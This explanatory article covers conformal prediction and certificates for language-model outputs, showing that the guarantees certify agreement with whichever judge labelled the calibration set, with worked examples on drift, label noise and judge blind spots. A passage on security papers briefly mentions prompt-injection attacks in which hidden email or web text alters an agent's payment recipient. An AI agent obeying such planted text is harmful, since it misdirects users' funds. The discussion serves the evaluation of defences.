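# What a statistical correctness guarantee certifies when one judge supplies the ground truth

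## How a statistical guarantee on model outputs is made

A statistical correctness guarantee is a promise that the outputs of a machine-learning system are correct, or safe, with a stated probability such as 90%. Language models make errors that look just like their correct answers, so people who use them in medicine or law have good reason to want such a guarantee. Many methods for producing one descend from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. The analyst needs a sample of outputs that somebody has already marked as right or wrong, but does not need to know the model's internals or assume anything about the shape of the data.

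The *judge* is the person, team or AI model whose answers count as ground truth. An *item* is one model output together with its prompt. A *verdict* is the label the judge gives an item, such as correct or incorrect, safe or unsafe. The *calibration set* is the set of judged items from which the analyst computes the guarantee. A *coverage guarantee* is a promise that a stated event, such as "the output is judged correct", happens with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. If α is 0.10, the probability is at least 90%.

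### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. "Split" refers to dividing the data into one part for building the model and another for calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, using an image classifier that assigns a probability to every possible label. The aim is to return, for each new image, a set of labels that contains the right one 90% of the time. The procedure has four steps.

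1. Choose a score, a number that is larger when the model did worse on an item. In the image example it is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration items.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The half-brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new picture, return every label whose score would be at or below the threshold.

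Nobody can list every acceptable paragraph of text, so with language models researchers often calibrate a strictness setting instead. At the lowest setting, the system passes on whatever the model wrote. As the setting rises, the system withholds more, and at the highest setting it outputs nothing, which cannot be wrong. An item's score is the lowest setting at and above which the judge accepts what is left. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a setting that controls the deletion of doubtful claims from an answer. Steps 2 and 3 stay the same, and in step 4 the system applies the threshold setting to every new output.

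The guarantee holds however poor the model or the score. If the scores are random noise, though, the label sets become so large, or so little text remains, that the output is useless. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a system can only answer or abstain, its average error μ is above the target α, and the target applies to the answers it gives. The system then has to withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers to bring the average down to α, even if every withheld answer is completely wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calculates this minimum for a 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names in text. The model's average error was 24%, so a 10% target means abstaining on at least 15.6% of inputs.

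### Why the promise holds

The proof relies on one assumption, *exchangeability*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a list of random quantities as exchangeable if shuffling the list in any way leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The assumption fails if users start sending different kinds of prompt after calibration.

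Here the list consists of the n calibration items and the new one. If the items are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the analyst computes every score by the same rule and fixed that rule before looking at the calibration data. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) includes this step as a lemma. We also assume that no two scores are equal, which adding a little random noise can ensure.

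When all n + 1 scores are sorted from smallest to largest, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, because every order was equally likely. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The new score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it ranks among the first k of all n + 1 scores. The probability of this is k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n+1)(1−α). Rounding up adds less than 1 to (n+1)(1−α), so the probability is also below 1 − α + 1/(n+1). This argument doesn't depend on the outputs being language or on how good the model is.

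With n = 50 and α = 0.10, (n+1)(1−α) = 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. The threshold is therefore the 46th smallest of the 50 scores. The probability that a new item's score falls at or below it is 46/51, or 90.2%. Using the 45th score would give 45/51, or 88.2%, which is below the required 90%.

Fifty calibration items are too few for a 99% guarantee, which requires at least 99. At α = 0.01 the rank would be 51, and there is no 51st score, so the analyst could meet the guarantee only by returning every label or no text at all.

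### An average over items and over calibration sets

The 90% is *marginal* coverage, an average over the two random parts of the procedure, the new item and the calibration set. Users can misread what the guarantee means for either one.

The coverage guarantee is an average over new items. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A procedure that is always right for group A and always wrong for group B has 90% coverage. *Conditional coverage* is the stronger property of at least 90% coverage for every individual input. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee it in general unless it returns sets too large to be useful.

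The gap appears in real language-model outputs. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied the standard split method to short biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo and grouped the results by how many views the person's Wikipedia page had received. Coverage varied with popularity and was substantially lower for people whom the model's training text probably under-represents. They propose a guarantee that holds separately within each group on a list chosen in advance. To meet it, the system has to delete more from its answers about obscure people. The guarantee does not extend to subsets within a group or to groups left off the list.

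The calibration set is the less obvious source of variation. A different draw of 50 items would have produced a different threshold and therefore a different true coverage, which is the coverage the analyst would find by checking unlimited new items. For independent draws from one source, true coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. Angelopoulos and Bates present this result, which is due to Vovk. For n = 50 and α = 0.10, the distribution is Beta(46, 5), which has a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Roughly 43% of calibration sets therefore yield a true coverage below 90%, and about 11% yield less than 85%. The guarantee holds on average across calibration sets, but whoever deploys the system has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using 1,000 items as a rule of thumb, which typically puts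 true coverage between 88% and 92%.

Calibration sets of 50 or fewer examples occur in practice. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers from each of three datasets, split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. The share of answers that came out correct had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across splits. Part of that variation comes from testing rather than calibration, because a finite test set also adds randomness, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out.

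An analyst can also make the guarantee account for random variation in the calibration set. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, that the error rate is at most ε. For a single threshold and 50 calibration items, an analyst who wants to be 95% confident that true coverage is at least 90% has to set the threshold at the 49th smallest score instead of the 46th, which leaves one score above it.

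### Two relatives

Some failures come in degrees. A summary can miss one finding out of ten or all ten, and a yes-or-no event hides the difference. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, limits the expected size of a loss. The loss must have a known maximum B, and turning up the strictness dial must never increase it. The analyst picks the lowest setting at which

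(n/(n+1)) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The second term assigns the unseen item the largest possible loss, and the guarantee then follows from exchangeability, much as in the rank argument. With n = 50, α = 0.10 and B = 1, the losses on the calibration set may add up to at most 4.1. If each loss is 0 or 1, that allows at most four failures, the same limit as before, because split conformal prediction is the special case with a yes-or-no loss.

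Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the fraction of polyp pixels the program missed, and the target was 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average loss was 0.0987. They also show that the guarantee can fail by almost any amount if a stricter setting can sometimes increase the loss.

The other relative is the pass/fail *certificate*, a published claim that a system's failure rate is below a limit, at a stated confidence. It involves no dial. The analyst takes the system as it is and runs a hypothesis test on it, which Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set up as follows. The null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is α or more. The analyst counts failures among n judged items and issues the certificate only if the observed rate is so low that a system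 at the limit would rarely produce it. "Rarely" means with probability ζ, often 5%. In the direct form of the test, the observed rate may be at most

α − z × √(α(1−α)/n),

with z = 1.645 for ζ = 5%. For n = 50 and α = 0.10 the cutoff is about 3%, so the system passes with zero failures or one. Two failures in fifty, an observed rate of 4%, are too many to certify a rate below 10%.

The test protects against certifying a bad system, but with few items it also rejects many good ones. By the binomial formula, a system with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this 50-item test only about 28% of the time. With 500 items, the cutoff rises to 38 failures and the same system would pass almost every time. More items therefore help, as long as the verdicts on them are correct.

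### Where the verdicts come from

All three methods take a verdict on each calibration item as given. Split conformal prediction uses the verdict to compute the score, conformal risk control uses it to compute the loss, and the certificate uses it to count failures. Mohri and Hashimoto assume access to an "oracle" that answers yes or no. Feng and colleagues assume that the true label is a fixed function of the prompt and the output. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule for choosing the setting, but it also starts from a loss that is "known".

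In practice, the oracle is whoever or whatever was available and affordable. Mohri and Hashimoto allow for domain experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker. They found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research, so they labelled the answers themselves, using Google to check facts. Quach and colleagues generate X-ray reports as one of their tasks, and they compare each finding with a report by an expert radiologist. Kotte uses answer keys for benchmark questions, and a program checks whether the model's output matches. This works when a question has one short answer, but much less well for a paragraph of medical advice.

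AI models judge the outputs when the calibration set is too large for people to label. To avoid the expense of human annotation, Cherian and colleagues had a language model compare each claim in 8,516 biographies with passages from Wikipedia. For their medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and then judged whether a reference answer supported each claim in them. Physicians had written the reference answers for 201 of the questions, and a language model had written many of the others.

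## What the guarantee says when one judge labels the calibration set

Conformal factuality, introduced by Mohri and Hashimoto, is a method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer. In its guarantee, "correct" means whatever the judge who labeled the calibration set took it to mean. Every step of the method is simple, which makes it easy to trace how the judge's habits affect the guarantee.

### Filtering an answer

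Mohri and Hashimoto count an answer as correct if some body of reference knowledge entails it, meaning that the answer must be true if the reference is. If the reference includes the fact that Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, it entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" but not "Lincoln was born in Idaho". Less specific answers are easier to entail, and an empty answer follows from anything, so a system can be correct more often by saying less.

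In their version of the method, the system says less by deleting claims:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer, and a further prompt has GPT-4 split it into short, separate claims.
2. Each claim receives a confidence score. In the main experiments GPT-4 answers the same question five more times, and the score counts how many of the new answers support the claim.
3. The system deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below a threshold.
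4. GPT-4 merges the surviving claims back into running text.

Calibration sets the threshold in step 3. The judge marks every claim in the calibration answers as acceptable or not. Each answer's score is the confidence of its highest-confidence rejected claim, because the filter has to delete that claim before the judge would accept the rest. An answer with no rejected claims gets the lowest possible score. The threshold is the score at the rank that split conformal prediction prescribes. With 50 calibration answers and a 90% guarantee, that is the 46th smallest score.

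The judge looks at each claim once and never sees the shortened answers. This saves a lot of labelling, but it assumes that the merging step neither adds nor removes a claim. If GPT-4 adds a new error while joining sentences, the guarantee does not cover it.

When GPT-4 wrote short biographies, about a quarter of its original answers contained no claim that Mohri and Hashimoto considered wrong. Filtering could raise that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share of correct answers by around 15 percentage points.

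### Who labelled the answers

Mohri and Hashimoto themselves labelled the answers for the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: biographies, questions people had typed into Google, and mathematics problems. They finished labelling before running any experiments, so they could not have adjusted a verdict to improve a result.

Each claim got one of four labels: factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. Factual and subjective claims counted as correct, and unverifiable and false claims counted as errors. Whether a claim counts as correct can therefore depend on how the judge interprets the labels. In one of the published examples, GPT-4 describes the Venezuelan athlete Roxana Diaz as "one of the most successful athletes in her country". Two judges could both follow the instructions and label this claim differently. One might call it subjective, and it would count as correct. Another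 might look for a ranking of Venezuelan athletes, find none and call the claim unverifiable, and it would count as an error.

Mohri and Hashimoto do not report how many people labelled each item or how often labellers agreed. The paper has two authors, so presumably one or two people labelled each item. Their discussion of limitations covers differences between kinds of input, chance variation from drawing one small calibration set, and inputs that change over time, but does not mention the labeller.

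A footnote states that the guarantee holds for any definition of entailment and any source of verdicts, provided the judge accepts an empty answer. This generality is useful because the same theorem covers every application, but it also means that the theorem does not require the judge to be accurate.

### The theorem with the judge written in

Cherian and colleagues restate the guarantee with a label W for each claim, where W = 1 means that the claim is true. In practice a particular judge supplies W, so the label should carry the judge's name. Let W_A(c) = 1 if judge A accepts claim c and 0 if A rejects it, and let p(c) be the confidence score of the claim. The score of answer i is then

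S_i(A) = the largest p(c) among the claims in answer i with W_A(c) = 0,

and the threshold τ(A) is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n calibration scores. The theorem becomes

P(judge A would accept every claim in the new answer with p(c) > τ(A)) ≥ 1 − α.

The rank argument proves this without changes. It requires the calibration answers and the new answer, each paired with A's verdicts on it, to be exchangeable. Nobody judges the new answer, so the guarantee is about the verdicts A would give if asked. "Judge A" includes A's instructions and sources. If the same person started to count subjective claims as errors, they would be a different judge for the purposes of the theorem.

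The theorem assumes very little about the judge, as two absurd examples show. The first judge accepts every claim. All the scores are then as low as possible, the filter deletes nothing, and the guarantee is true because this judge would certainly accept the next answer. The second judge tosses a coin for each claim. The guarantee still holds, but any answer with at least one claim left has at most a 50% chance of passing, so the system has to return an empty answer at least 80% of the time to reach 90% acceptance. The 90% figure gives no information about whether the text is true in either case.

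Real judges are far better than this, but how much better depends on the judge, and the user has to learn that from a source other than the theorem.

### Why a held-out test cannot expose the judge

Researchers usually check a guarantee by holding back some labelled items, calibrating on the rest and counting how often the outputs for the held-back items are correct. Mohri and Hashimoto did this with 1,000 random half-splits, and the average share of correct answers closely followed the target.

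If no scores are tied, a careless judge, a biased judge and an excellent one would all produce the same average pass rate. With α = 0.20 and 25 calibration answers, the threshold is the 21st smallest calibration score, since 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21. Once a judge has labelled all 50 answers, their scores are fixed. Splitting them at random into calibration and test halves makes a test score equally likely to take any of the 26 ranks among itself and the 25 calibration scores. The average pass rate over all possible splits is therefore 21/26, or 80.8%, whatever the 50 scores are.

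The test can still reveal a programming error or a threshold taken from the wrong rank, but not a judge's belief in a common myth, because the judge accepts the myth as readily in the test half as in the calibration half. Having the same judge label 5,000 more answers would not help. The share of text that survives the filter varies with the judge, but a large share could mean either that the model is accurate or that the judge is lenient.

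### What a second judge would accept

Suppose a hospital buys a system with a 90% guarantee that judge A calibrated, and the hospital's own reviewer, judge B, will have to live with the outputs. Let c be the share of outputs accepted by A that B would reject. B accepts at least those outputs that both judges accept, so

P(B accepts) ≥ P(A accepts) × (1 − c) ≥ (1 − α)(1 − c).

With α = 0.10 and c = 0.08, the floor is 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8%. The buyer's reviewer may therefore reject about 17 outputs in 100, although the guarantee appeared to allow 10.

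This is a worst case, because B may also accept some outputs that A rejects. If A accepts exactly 90% and B would accept half of the remaining 10%, B accepts 87.8% in total. If B would accept all of them, B accepts 92.8%, more than A does. The buyer cannot tell from the guarantee which case applies.

Two judges with similar standards can still disagree on 8% of whole answers, because a single bad claim makes an answer fail. Suppose a typical answer has eight surviving claims, and B independently rejects 1% of the claims that A accepts. B then rejects 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, of the answers that A accepts. With twenty surviving claims, the figure is 18%. Reporting that two judges agree on 99% of claims can therefore hide substantial disagreement over whole answers, which are what the user cares about.

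The value of c has to be measured on the outputs that the system releases after filtering. Judges could disagree more over raw answers, because the filter deletes many of the doubtful claims they argue about, and c can change whenever the threshold does. A small sample also gives an imprecise estimate of c. If B rejects 4 of 50 outputs that A accepted, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 2% to 19%, so the floor could be anywhere between 73% and 88%.

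The analyst could try to compensate by setting a stricter guarantee for A. If c, the share of A-accepted outputs that B rejects, stays at 0.08, securing 90% for B requires A to accept at least 0.90/0.92, or 97.8%, of outputs, which means setting α at about 0.02. If c stays above 10%, no choice of α is enough, because B would reject more than 10% of the outputs even if A accepted all of them. A stricter filter may lower c by leaving less to disagree about, and c reaches zero when every answer is empty. Short of that, the analyst needs B's verdicts to know how c changes.

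### How a few verdicts set the threshold

The second-judge bound applies when the filter stays fixed and a different person inspects the output. If the second judge labels the calibration set instead, the filter changes, and with 50 items it can change a lot. Suppose the eight highest scores under judge A are as follows.

| Rank | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
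| Score | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the 46th score, 0.70. Suppose a more lenient judge accepts every claim in two of the top four answers, including the claims that gave them their high scores. Those two scores fall to the bottom of the list, the scores that were below them move up two ranks, and the 46th score is now 0.62. The system will now release claims with confidence between 0.62 and 0.70, which it would have deleted before.

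A stricter judge has the opposite effect. If this judge finds fault with one very confident claim in each of two answers that A passed in full, those answers move to the top of the list and the threshold becomes 0.85. Each answer that crosses the threshold changes the acceptance rate by 1/51, or about two percentage points. By A's standard, always using the 44th score would give 86.3% acceptance, and always using the 48th would give 94.1%.

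Most verdicts do not affect the threshold. If the judge already rejects a claim with confidence 0.9, rejecting another claim in the same answer with confidence 0.5 does not change the answer's score. The influential verdicts are rejections of claims that the model repeats confidently. Some of these claims are serious errors by the model, while others are rejected because the judge misread a source or applied an unusual standard. The calculation does not distinguish between these cases. With 50 answers and α = 0.02, the threshold is the largest score, so a single verdict can decide how much the system deletes from every future answer.

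Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, identified this dependence on one extreme claim as a weakness of the earlier method, though they were concerned about errors in the confidence score rather than in the verdict. Their method ranks the claims in an answer from highest to lowest confidence and multiplies their estimated probabilities of being true until the product falls below a threshold. In a test on medical questions with a 90% target, it kept 50% of the claims on average, compared with 2% for the original method. Part of the gain came from better confidence scores. However, an answer's score still depends on the position of the first claim that the judge rejects, so changing the verdict on that claim changes the score.

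Mohri and Hashimoto also offer a looser target, which requires only a certain fraction of the remaining claims to be correct. If the fraction is set at 70%, one rejected claim matters less, but it still raises an answer's score if it is among the three most confident claims, because a set of three claims with one error is only 67% correct.

A larger calibration set reduces the effect of isolated labeling errors, but not of systematic ones. With 1,000 answers, the threshold is the 901st score, and two changed verdicts move it by at most two ranks, or about 0.2 percentage points. But a judge who is lenient about the decisive claim in 4% of answers can shift the threshold by two ranks in a set of 50 or by forty in a set of 1,000, which changes acceptance by about four percentage points in both cases.

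### Retest noise and drift

The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same claim at different times. A person may accept a claim on Monday and reject it on Thursday, and an AI judge that samples its replies at random may change its verdict within a minute. An *occasion* is a single time at which a judge gives a verdict. Whether variation between occasions damages the guarantee depends on how it is spread over the items.

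Suppose first that the variation in judge A's verdicts is independent from item to item and that its pattern stays the same after calibration. Each verdict is then partly chance, but the pairs of answers and verdicts are still exchangeable, so the guarantee already accounts for this retest noise. It covers the event that A accepts the new answer when asked once, whether or not that verdict is a slip.

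The slips still affect how strict the filter is. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of all non-empty answers for no good reason. If the system always returns some text and the target is 90% acceptance, these slips use up half of the permitted rejections, and only about 5% of answers can be ones the judge would reject on reflection. The filter therefore has to be stricter than it would be with a more consistent judge. If a tired judge overlooks errors instead, the filter will be too loose. An analyst who knows how often each kind of slip occurs can sometimes correct for them, but the conformal calculation doesn't do this by itself.

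Drift occurs when the judge's standard changes between calibration and use. An operator may replace the AI model that acts as judge, an employer may rewrite the labelling instructions, or a person may grow stricter with experience. The calibration verdicts and the new one then reflect different standards, so they are not exchangeable, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies to the judge's current verdicts. The second-judge bound still gives a floor, with the later judge in place of B. If the later judge would reject 8% of the outputs that the earlier judge would have accepted, acceptance may be as low as 82.8%.

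A single mood can also bias all the labels. If a person labels all 50 answers on one irritable afternoon, the verdicts may be consistent with one another but too harsh by that person's normal standard. These errors share a cause, so they don't average out across the answers. Shuffling the answers beforehand doesn't help, because the next verdict would still come on another day.

Existing corrections for changing conditions mostly deal with changing inputs. Noh and colleagues tested one by putting easier medical questions in the calibration set and harder ones in the test set, while keeping the labelling procedure fixed. At a target of 80%, coverage fell to 65% in one group of questions. They then resampled the calibration set so that its measurable features, such as prompt and answer length, resembled those of the test set, and coverage in that group rose to 84%. This correction works only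 if the change shows up in the questions and answers. When only the judge changes, those stay the same, so the analyst has to ask the current judge to relabel some of the old items.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sensibly uses the word "certificate" only when exchangeability holds or after recalibration under the new conditions. For old thresholds kept under new conditions, it reports only whether the observed error rate stayed within its limit.

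### Where recent guarantees get their labels

How much this matters depends on where the labels come from. An *answer key*, such as the final number in an arithmetic problem, fixes the right label before anyone sees the output, while a judge decides after reading it. Four papers from 2026 use a mixture of the two, sometimes within the same paper.

Noh and colleagues guarantee, separately for each group of questions on a chosen list, that a filtered answer contains no false claim. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, sample several answers from a model and return a set of them that contains at least one correct answer with the stated probability. Their threshold varies with the difficulty of the prompt.

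The other two papers concern security. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify guardrails, which are filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs, and limit the share of attacks they let through. Rahman and colleagues study AI agents that call tools, such as a payment program, and limit how often hidden text in an email or web page changes a sensitive field, such as the recipient's account, against the user's wishes.

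| Guarantee | Test data | Source of the labels | Key or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noh and colleagues | Medical questions; biographies | GPT-3.5-Turbo, comparing claims with reference text | One AI judge |
| Noh and colleagues | Questions from experts in 32 fields | The experts who wrote the questions | Many human judges |
| Ye and colleagues | Arithmetic problems; trivia questions | Reference answers in the benchmarks | Answer key |
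| Jawad and colleagues | Documents with or without a hidden attack | Whether the benchmark inserted an attack | Answer key |
| Jawad and colleagues | Leaks of confidential instructions, the 196 examples they generated | Two annotators with joint review | One small team |
| Jawad and colleagues | Disclosure of private information | Annotations from an earlier safety dataset | Judges from another project |
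| Rahman and colleagues | Simulated attacks on agents | The attacker's text in the benchmark | Answer key |

The papers' titles can mislead readers about where the labels came from. The "multi-LLM" method of Noh and colleagues uses three language models only to produce confidence scores. For the medical questions and biographies, Noh and colleagues reused labels that GPT-3.5-Turbo alone had supplied for Cherian and colleagues, so two sets of published results now depend on one AI judge's labeling habits. In the guardrail paper, the "LLM-as-a-judge" is the filter under test and does not supply the labels. When Jawad and colleagues warn that changing the judge model can invalidate the certificate, they mean changing the system they certified.

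Noh and colleagues' results also support the point about held-out tests. Average coverage was within about one percentage point of the 80%, 90% and 95% targets on all three datasets, both with GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels and with the experts'. We would expect this from the rank argument whatever the source of the labels, so it is not evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo would agree with an expert.

There is some evidence that AI judges would disagree with one another. Noh and colleagues tested which medical claims labelled "false" each language model would also call false, and found little overlap between the models' selections. This disagreement helps the confidence score, since models that make different mistakes can correct one another. But it might also have produced different thresholds if each model in turn had labelled the calibration set. The thresholds would probably differ less than this comparison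 suggests, because the models were given only the question and the claim, while GPT-3.5-Turbo had a reference text when it supplied the labels.

The guarantee means something different for the experts' questions than it does with a single judge, because 484 people wrote questions from their professional lives and then checked claims in the models' answers. If new users resemble those experts, the guarantee is about whether the person who asked the question would accept the answer. No one person's standard determines all the labels, although each expert's quirks still affect the labels they gave.

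Answer keys remove most of these worries within a benchmark. Two people grading an arithmetic problem against the same key would almost always reach the same verdict, whatever their severity or mood. The key still depends on its writer's decisions, including which alternative spellings or phrasings count as matches. Ye and colleagues also test their method on photo captions, where many sentences can be right and some rule or judge has to decide which ones pass.

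Keys are also hard to obtain outside the benchmark. Rahman and colleagues can tell that an attack changed a payment because they know the attacker's text. In a real company's email, someone has to judge whether a new account number was fraud or a supplier's genuine change of bank. Recalibrating on live data, which they recommend when conditions change, would therefore often mean replacing the key with a judge.

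All of these methods use one final label per item. Even the joint review by two annotators produces a single agreed label, with no record of how often the two initially disagreed. These labels are not enough to calculate c, which requires a second judge's verdicts on the same filtered outputs.

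## When a judge's errors can be treated as noise and corrected

All hand-labelled data contain mistakes, which statisticians often model as random noise. If a judge's errors behave like noise, a guarantee computed from that judge's verdicts may still hold for the correct labels, or the analyst may be able to adjust it so that it does.

### Why random errors often do little harm

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that users can usually ignore label noise. Their main example is CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures, each sorted into one of ten categories by about 50 people. They calibrated an image classifier on one person's label per picture, then checked how often the resulting label sets contained the majority label. The single labels differed from the majority label on about 5% of pictures. With a target of 90%, the sets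 contained the majority label about 93% of the time, so the noise had made them larger than they needed to be.

The classifier usually gives a mistaken label a low probability, so the picture gets a high score. High scores raise the threshold, which makes the label sets larger and more likely to include the right label.

Einbinder and colleagues prove this under specific conditions. Their main result for classification assumes that random noise replaces some of the true labels with labels drawn uniformly from all the categories, and that the model ranks the categories for each picture in the correct order of probability. For numerical labels such as ratings, the noise must be symmetric around zero, or at least spread the labels out without moving their average. In a test on photographs rated for beauty, they calibrated on the average rating from ten people and tried to cover the average from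 about 200. The intervals again covered more than 90%.

The same paper also describes exceptions. For any noise, some choice of score makes coverage worse than it would be with clean labels. In simulations, coverage fell below 90% when the noise moved labels from the rarest category to the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues point out that this can happen in medicine, where an annotator may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. Coverage also fell when the noise pulled numerical labels toward the mean. Noise that always pushed them upward lowered coverage too, though not if the model had learned from clean data. The abstract describes correction as unnecessary except in "pathological" cases, but these look like ordinary habits. Lenient raters push scores up, and raters who avoid the ends of the scale pull them toward the middle.

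### How far coverage can move

*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) calculates the size and direction of the change in coverage when the method sets a separate threshold for each label. For the label "cat", let Δ be the share of true cats that score at or below the threshold, minus the share of pictures labelled "cat" that do. Coverage for true cats is then at least 1 − α plus the average of Δ over calibration sets, and at most slightly more. If 90% of the pictures labelled "cat" score at or below the threshold but 94% of the true cats do, coverage is about 94%. If only 85% of the true cats do, coverage is about 85%. This result holds however the errors arise.

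Sesia and colleagues need two further assumptions to show that Δ is never negative. The first is that the judge's chance of giving each label depends only on the item's true label, so the judge is equally likely to mistake any cat for a dog. The second is that the model tends to give "cat" a lower score on pictures of cats than on other pictures. They concede that it is unclear how to check the second assumption in practice.

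With the first assumption and known error rates, an analyst can also undo the noise. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, start with the case in which chance replaces a share ε of the labels with labels drawn uniformly from K categories. For any threshold,

noisy coverage = (1 − ε) × true coverage + ε × (average set size / K).

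The last factor is the chance that a set contains a random label. The analyst can estimate every term except the true coverage, and can therefore solve for it. Suppose ε is 0.10, there are 100 categories and the sets contain five labels on average. A true coverage of 90% then corresponds to a noisy coverage of 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 81.5%. Requiring the sets to cover 90% of the noisy labels would make them larger than necessary.

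For less uniform errors, the single number ε becomes a matrix of error rates between true and recorded labels. The matrix must be invertible and known, although one version of the method by Sesia and colleagues needs only bounds on its inverse. The matrix is sometimes known, for example when an organisation scrambles labels on purpose to protect people's privacy.

In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) apply the same idea to numerical labels. They estimated people's ages from chest X-rays and added random errors to the ages in the calibration set. Without a correction, intervals with a 90% target covered the true age 96.1% of the time. Correcting for the right amount of noise lowered coverage to 90.6% and shortened the intervals by about 30%. When they assumed a quarter more noise than they had added, coverage fell to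 88.5%. They generated the noise themselves, so it was certain to satisfy the assumption that errors do not depend on the item.

### Blind spots

A judge's errors often depend on the item. Someone who believes a common myth will accept nearly every claim that repeats it, while catching most other false claims. If this judge accepts 20% of false claims overall, that figure is an average of nearly 100% on claims that repeat the myth and much less on the rest. The corrections assume that the judge has a 20% chance of accepting any given false claim.

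The CIFAR-10H result is less reassuring than it looks for the same reason. Few people would label 10,000 pictures, so the "one annotator" was probably a different person from one picture to the next. One person's odd idea of what a truck looks like would affect only a few labels, whereas it would affect every relevant item in a calibration set labeled by a single judge.

In claim filtering, which deletes doubtful claims from an answer, it also matters whether the judge errs by rejecting true claims or by accepting false ones. If a judge rejects every false claim and some true ones, any answer it accepts is free of false claims. The 90% guarantee then also holds for the truth, although the system deletes some true claims. Accepting a false claim can instead lower the threshold and let through more claims of the same kind.

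Purely random errors would mostly be harmless rejections of true claims. If 90 of 100 claims are true and a judge gets 5% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones wrong, we should expect 4.5 wrong rejections and only half a wrong acceptance. This is the claim-filtering version of the argument by Einbinder and colleagues. It may well apply to a knowledgeable but sloppy judge, but not to one who lacks the knowledge to spot an error, because that judge mostly errs by accepting false claims.

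Suppose half of all answers contain exactly one false claim, and the judge misses 20% of these claims but never rejects a true one. It then overlooks an error in 10 of every 100 answers. The target is that at most 10 answers in 100 still contain an error after filtering. An analyst who ignores the misses sets the threshold so that 10 answers in 100 still contain a claim the judge rejected. If the analyst knows the 20% miss rate, they can correct for it by allowing only 8, since 8/0.8 = 10.

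| Which false claims the judge misses | Wrong answers per 100, uncorrected | Wrong answers per 100, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 12.5 | 10 |
| The 20% in which the model is most confident | 20 | 18 |

In the second row, all ten missed claims survive the filter because the model assigns them high confidence. Although the analyst used the correct average miss rate, the guarantee is still wrong by eight percentage points.

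The second row is an extreme case, but there is reason to expect milder versions of it. A language model is likely to be confident about falsehoods that appear often in its training text, and an AI judge trained on similar text is likely to mark them correct. A human judge who checks claims against the websites that text came from might do the same. A good reference text should help, because the judge then needs to rely less on memory.

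### Correcting a cheap judge against trusted labels

The pass/fail certificate needs only an overall failure rate, which makes correction easier. Feng and colleagues correct a cheap AI judge by comparing it with a small set of human labels that they treat as the truth. Two numbers describe the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is R, then

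flagged rate = TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R.

Suppose TPR is 0.60, FPR is 0.01 and the judge flags 5% of outputs. The true failure rate is then (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or 6.8%. In 1,000 outputs, about 68 would be failures. The judge would flag about 41 of them, along with about 9 correct outputs, so the uncorrected estimate would be 5%.

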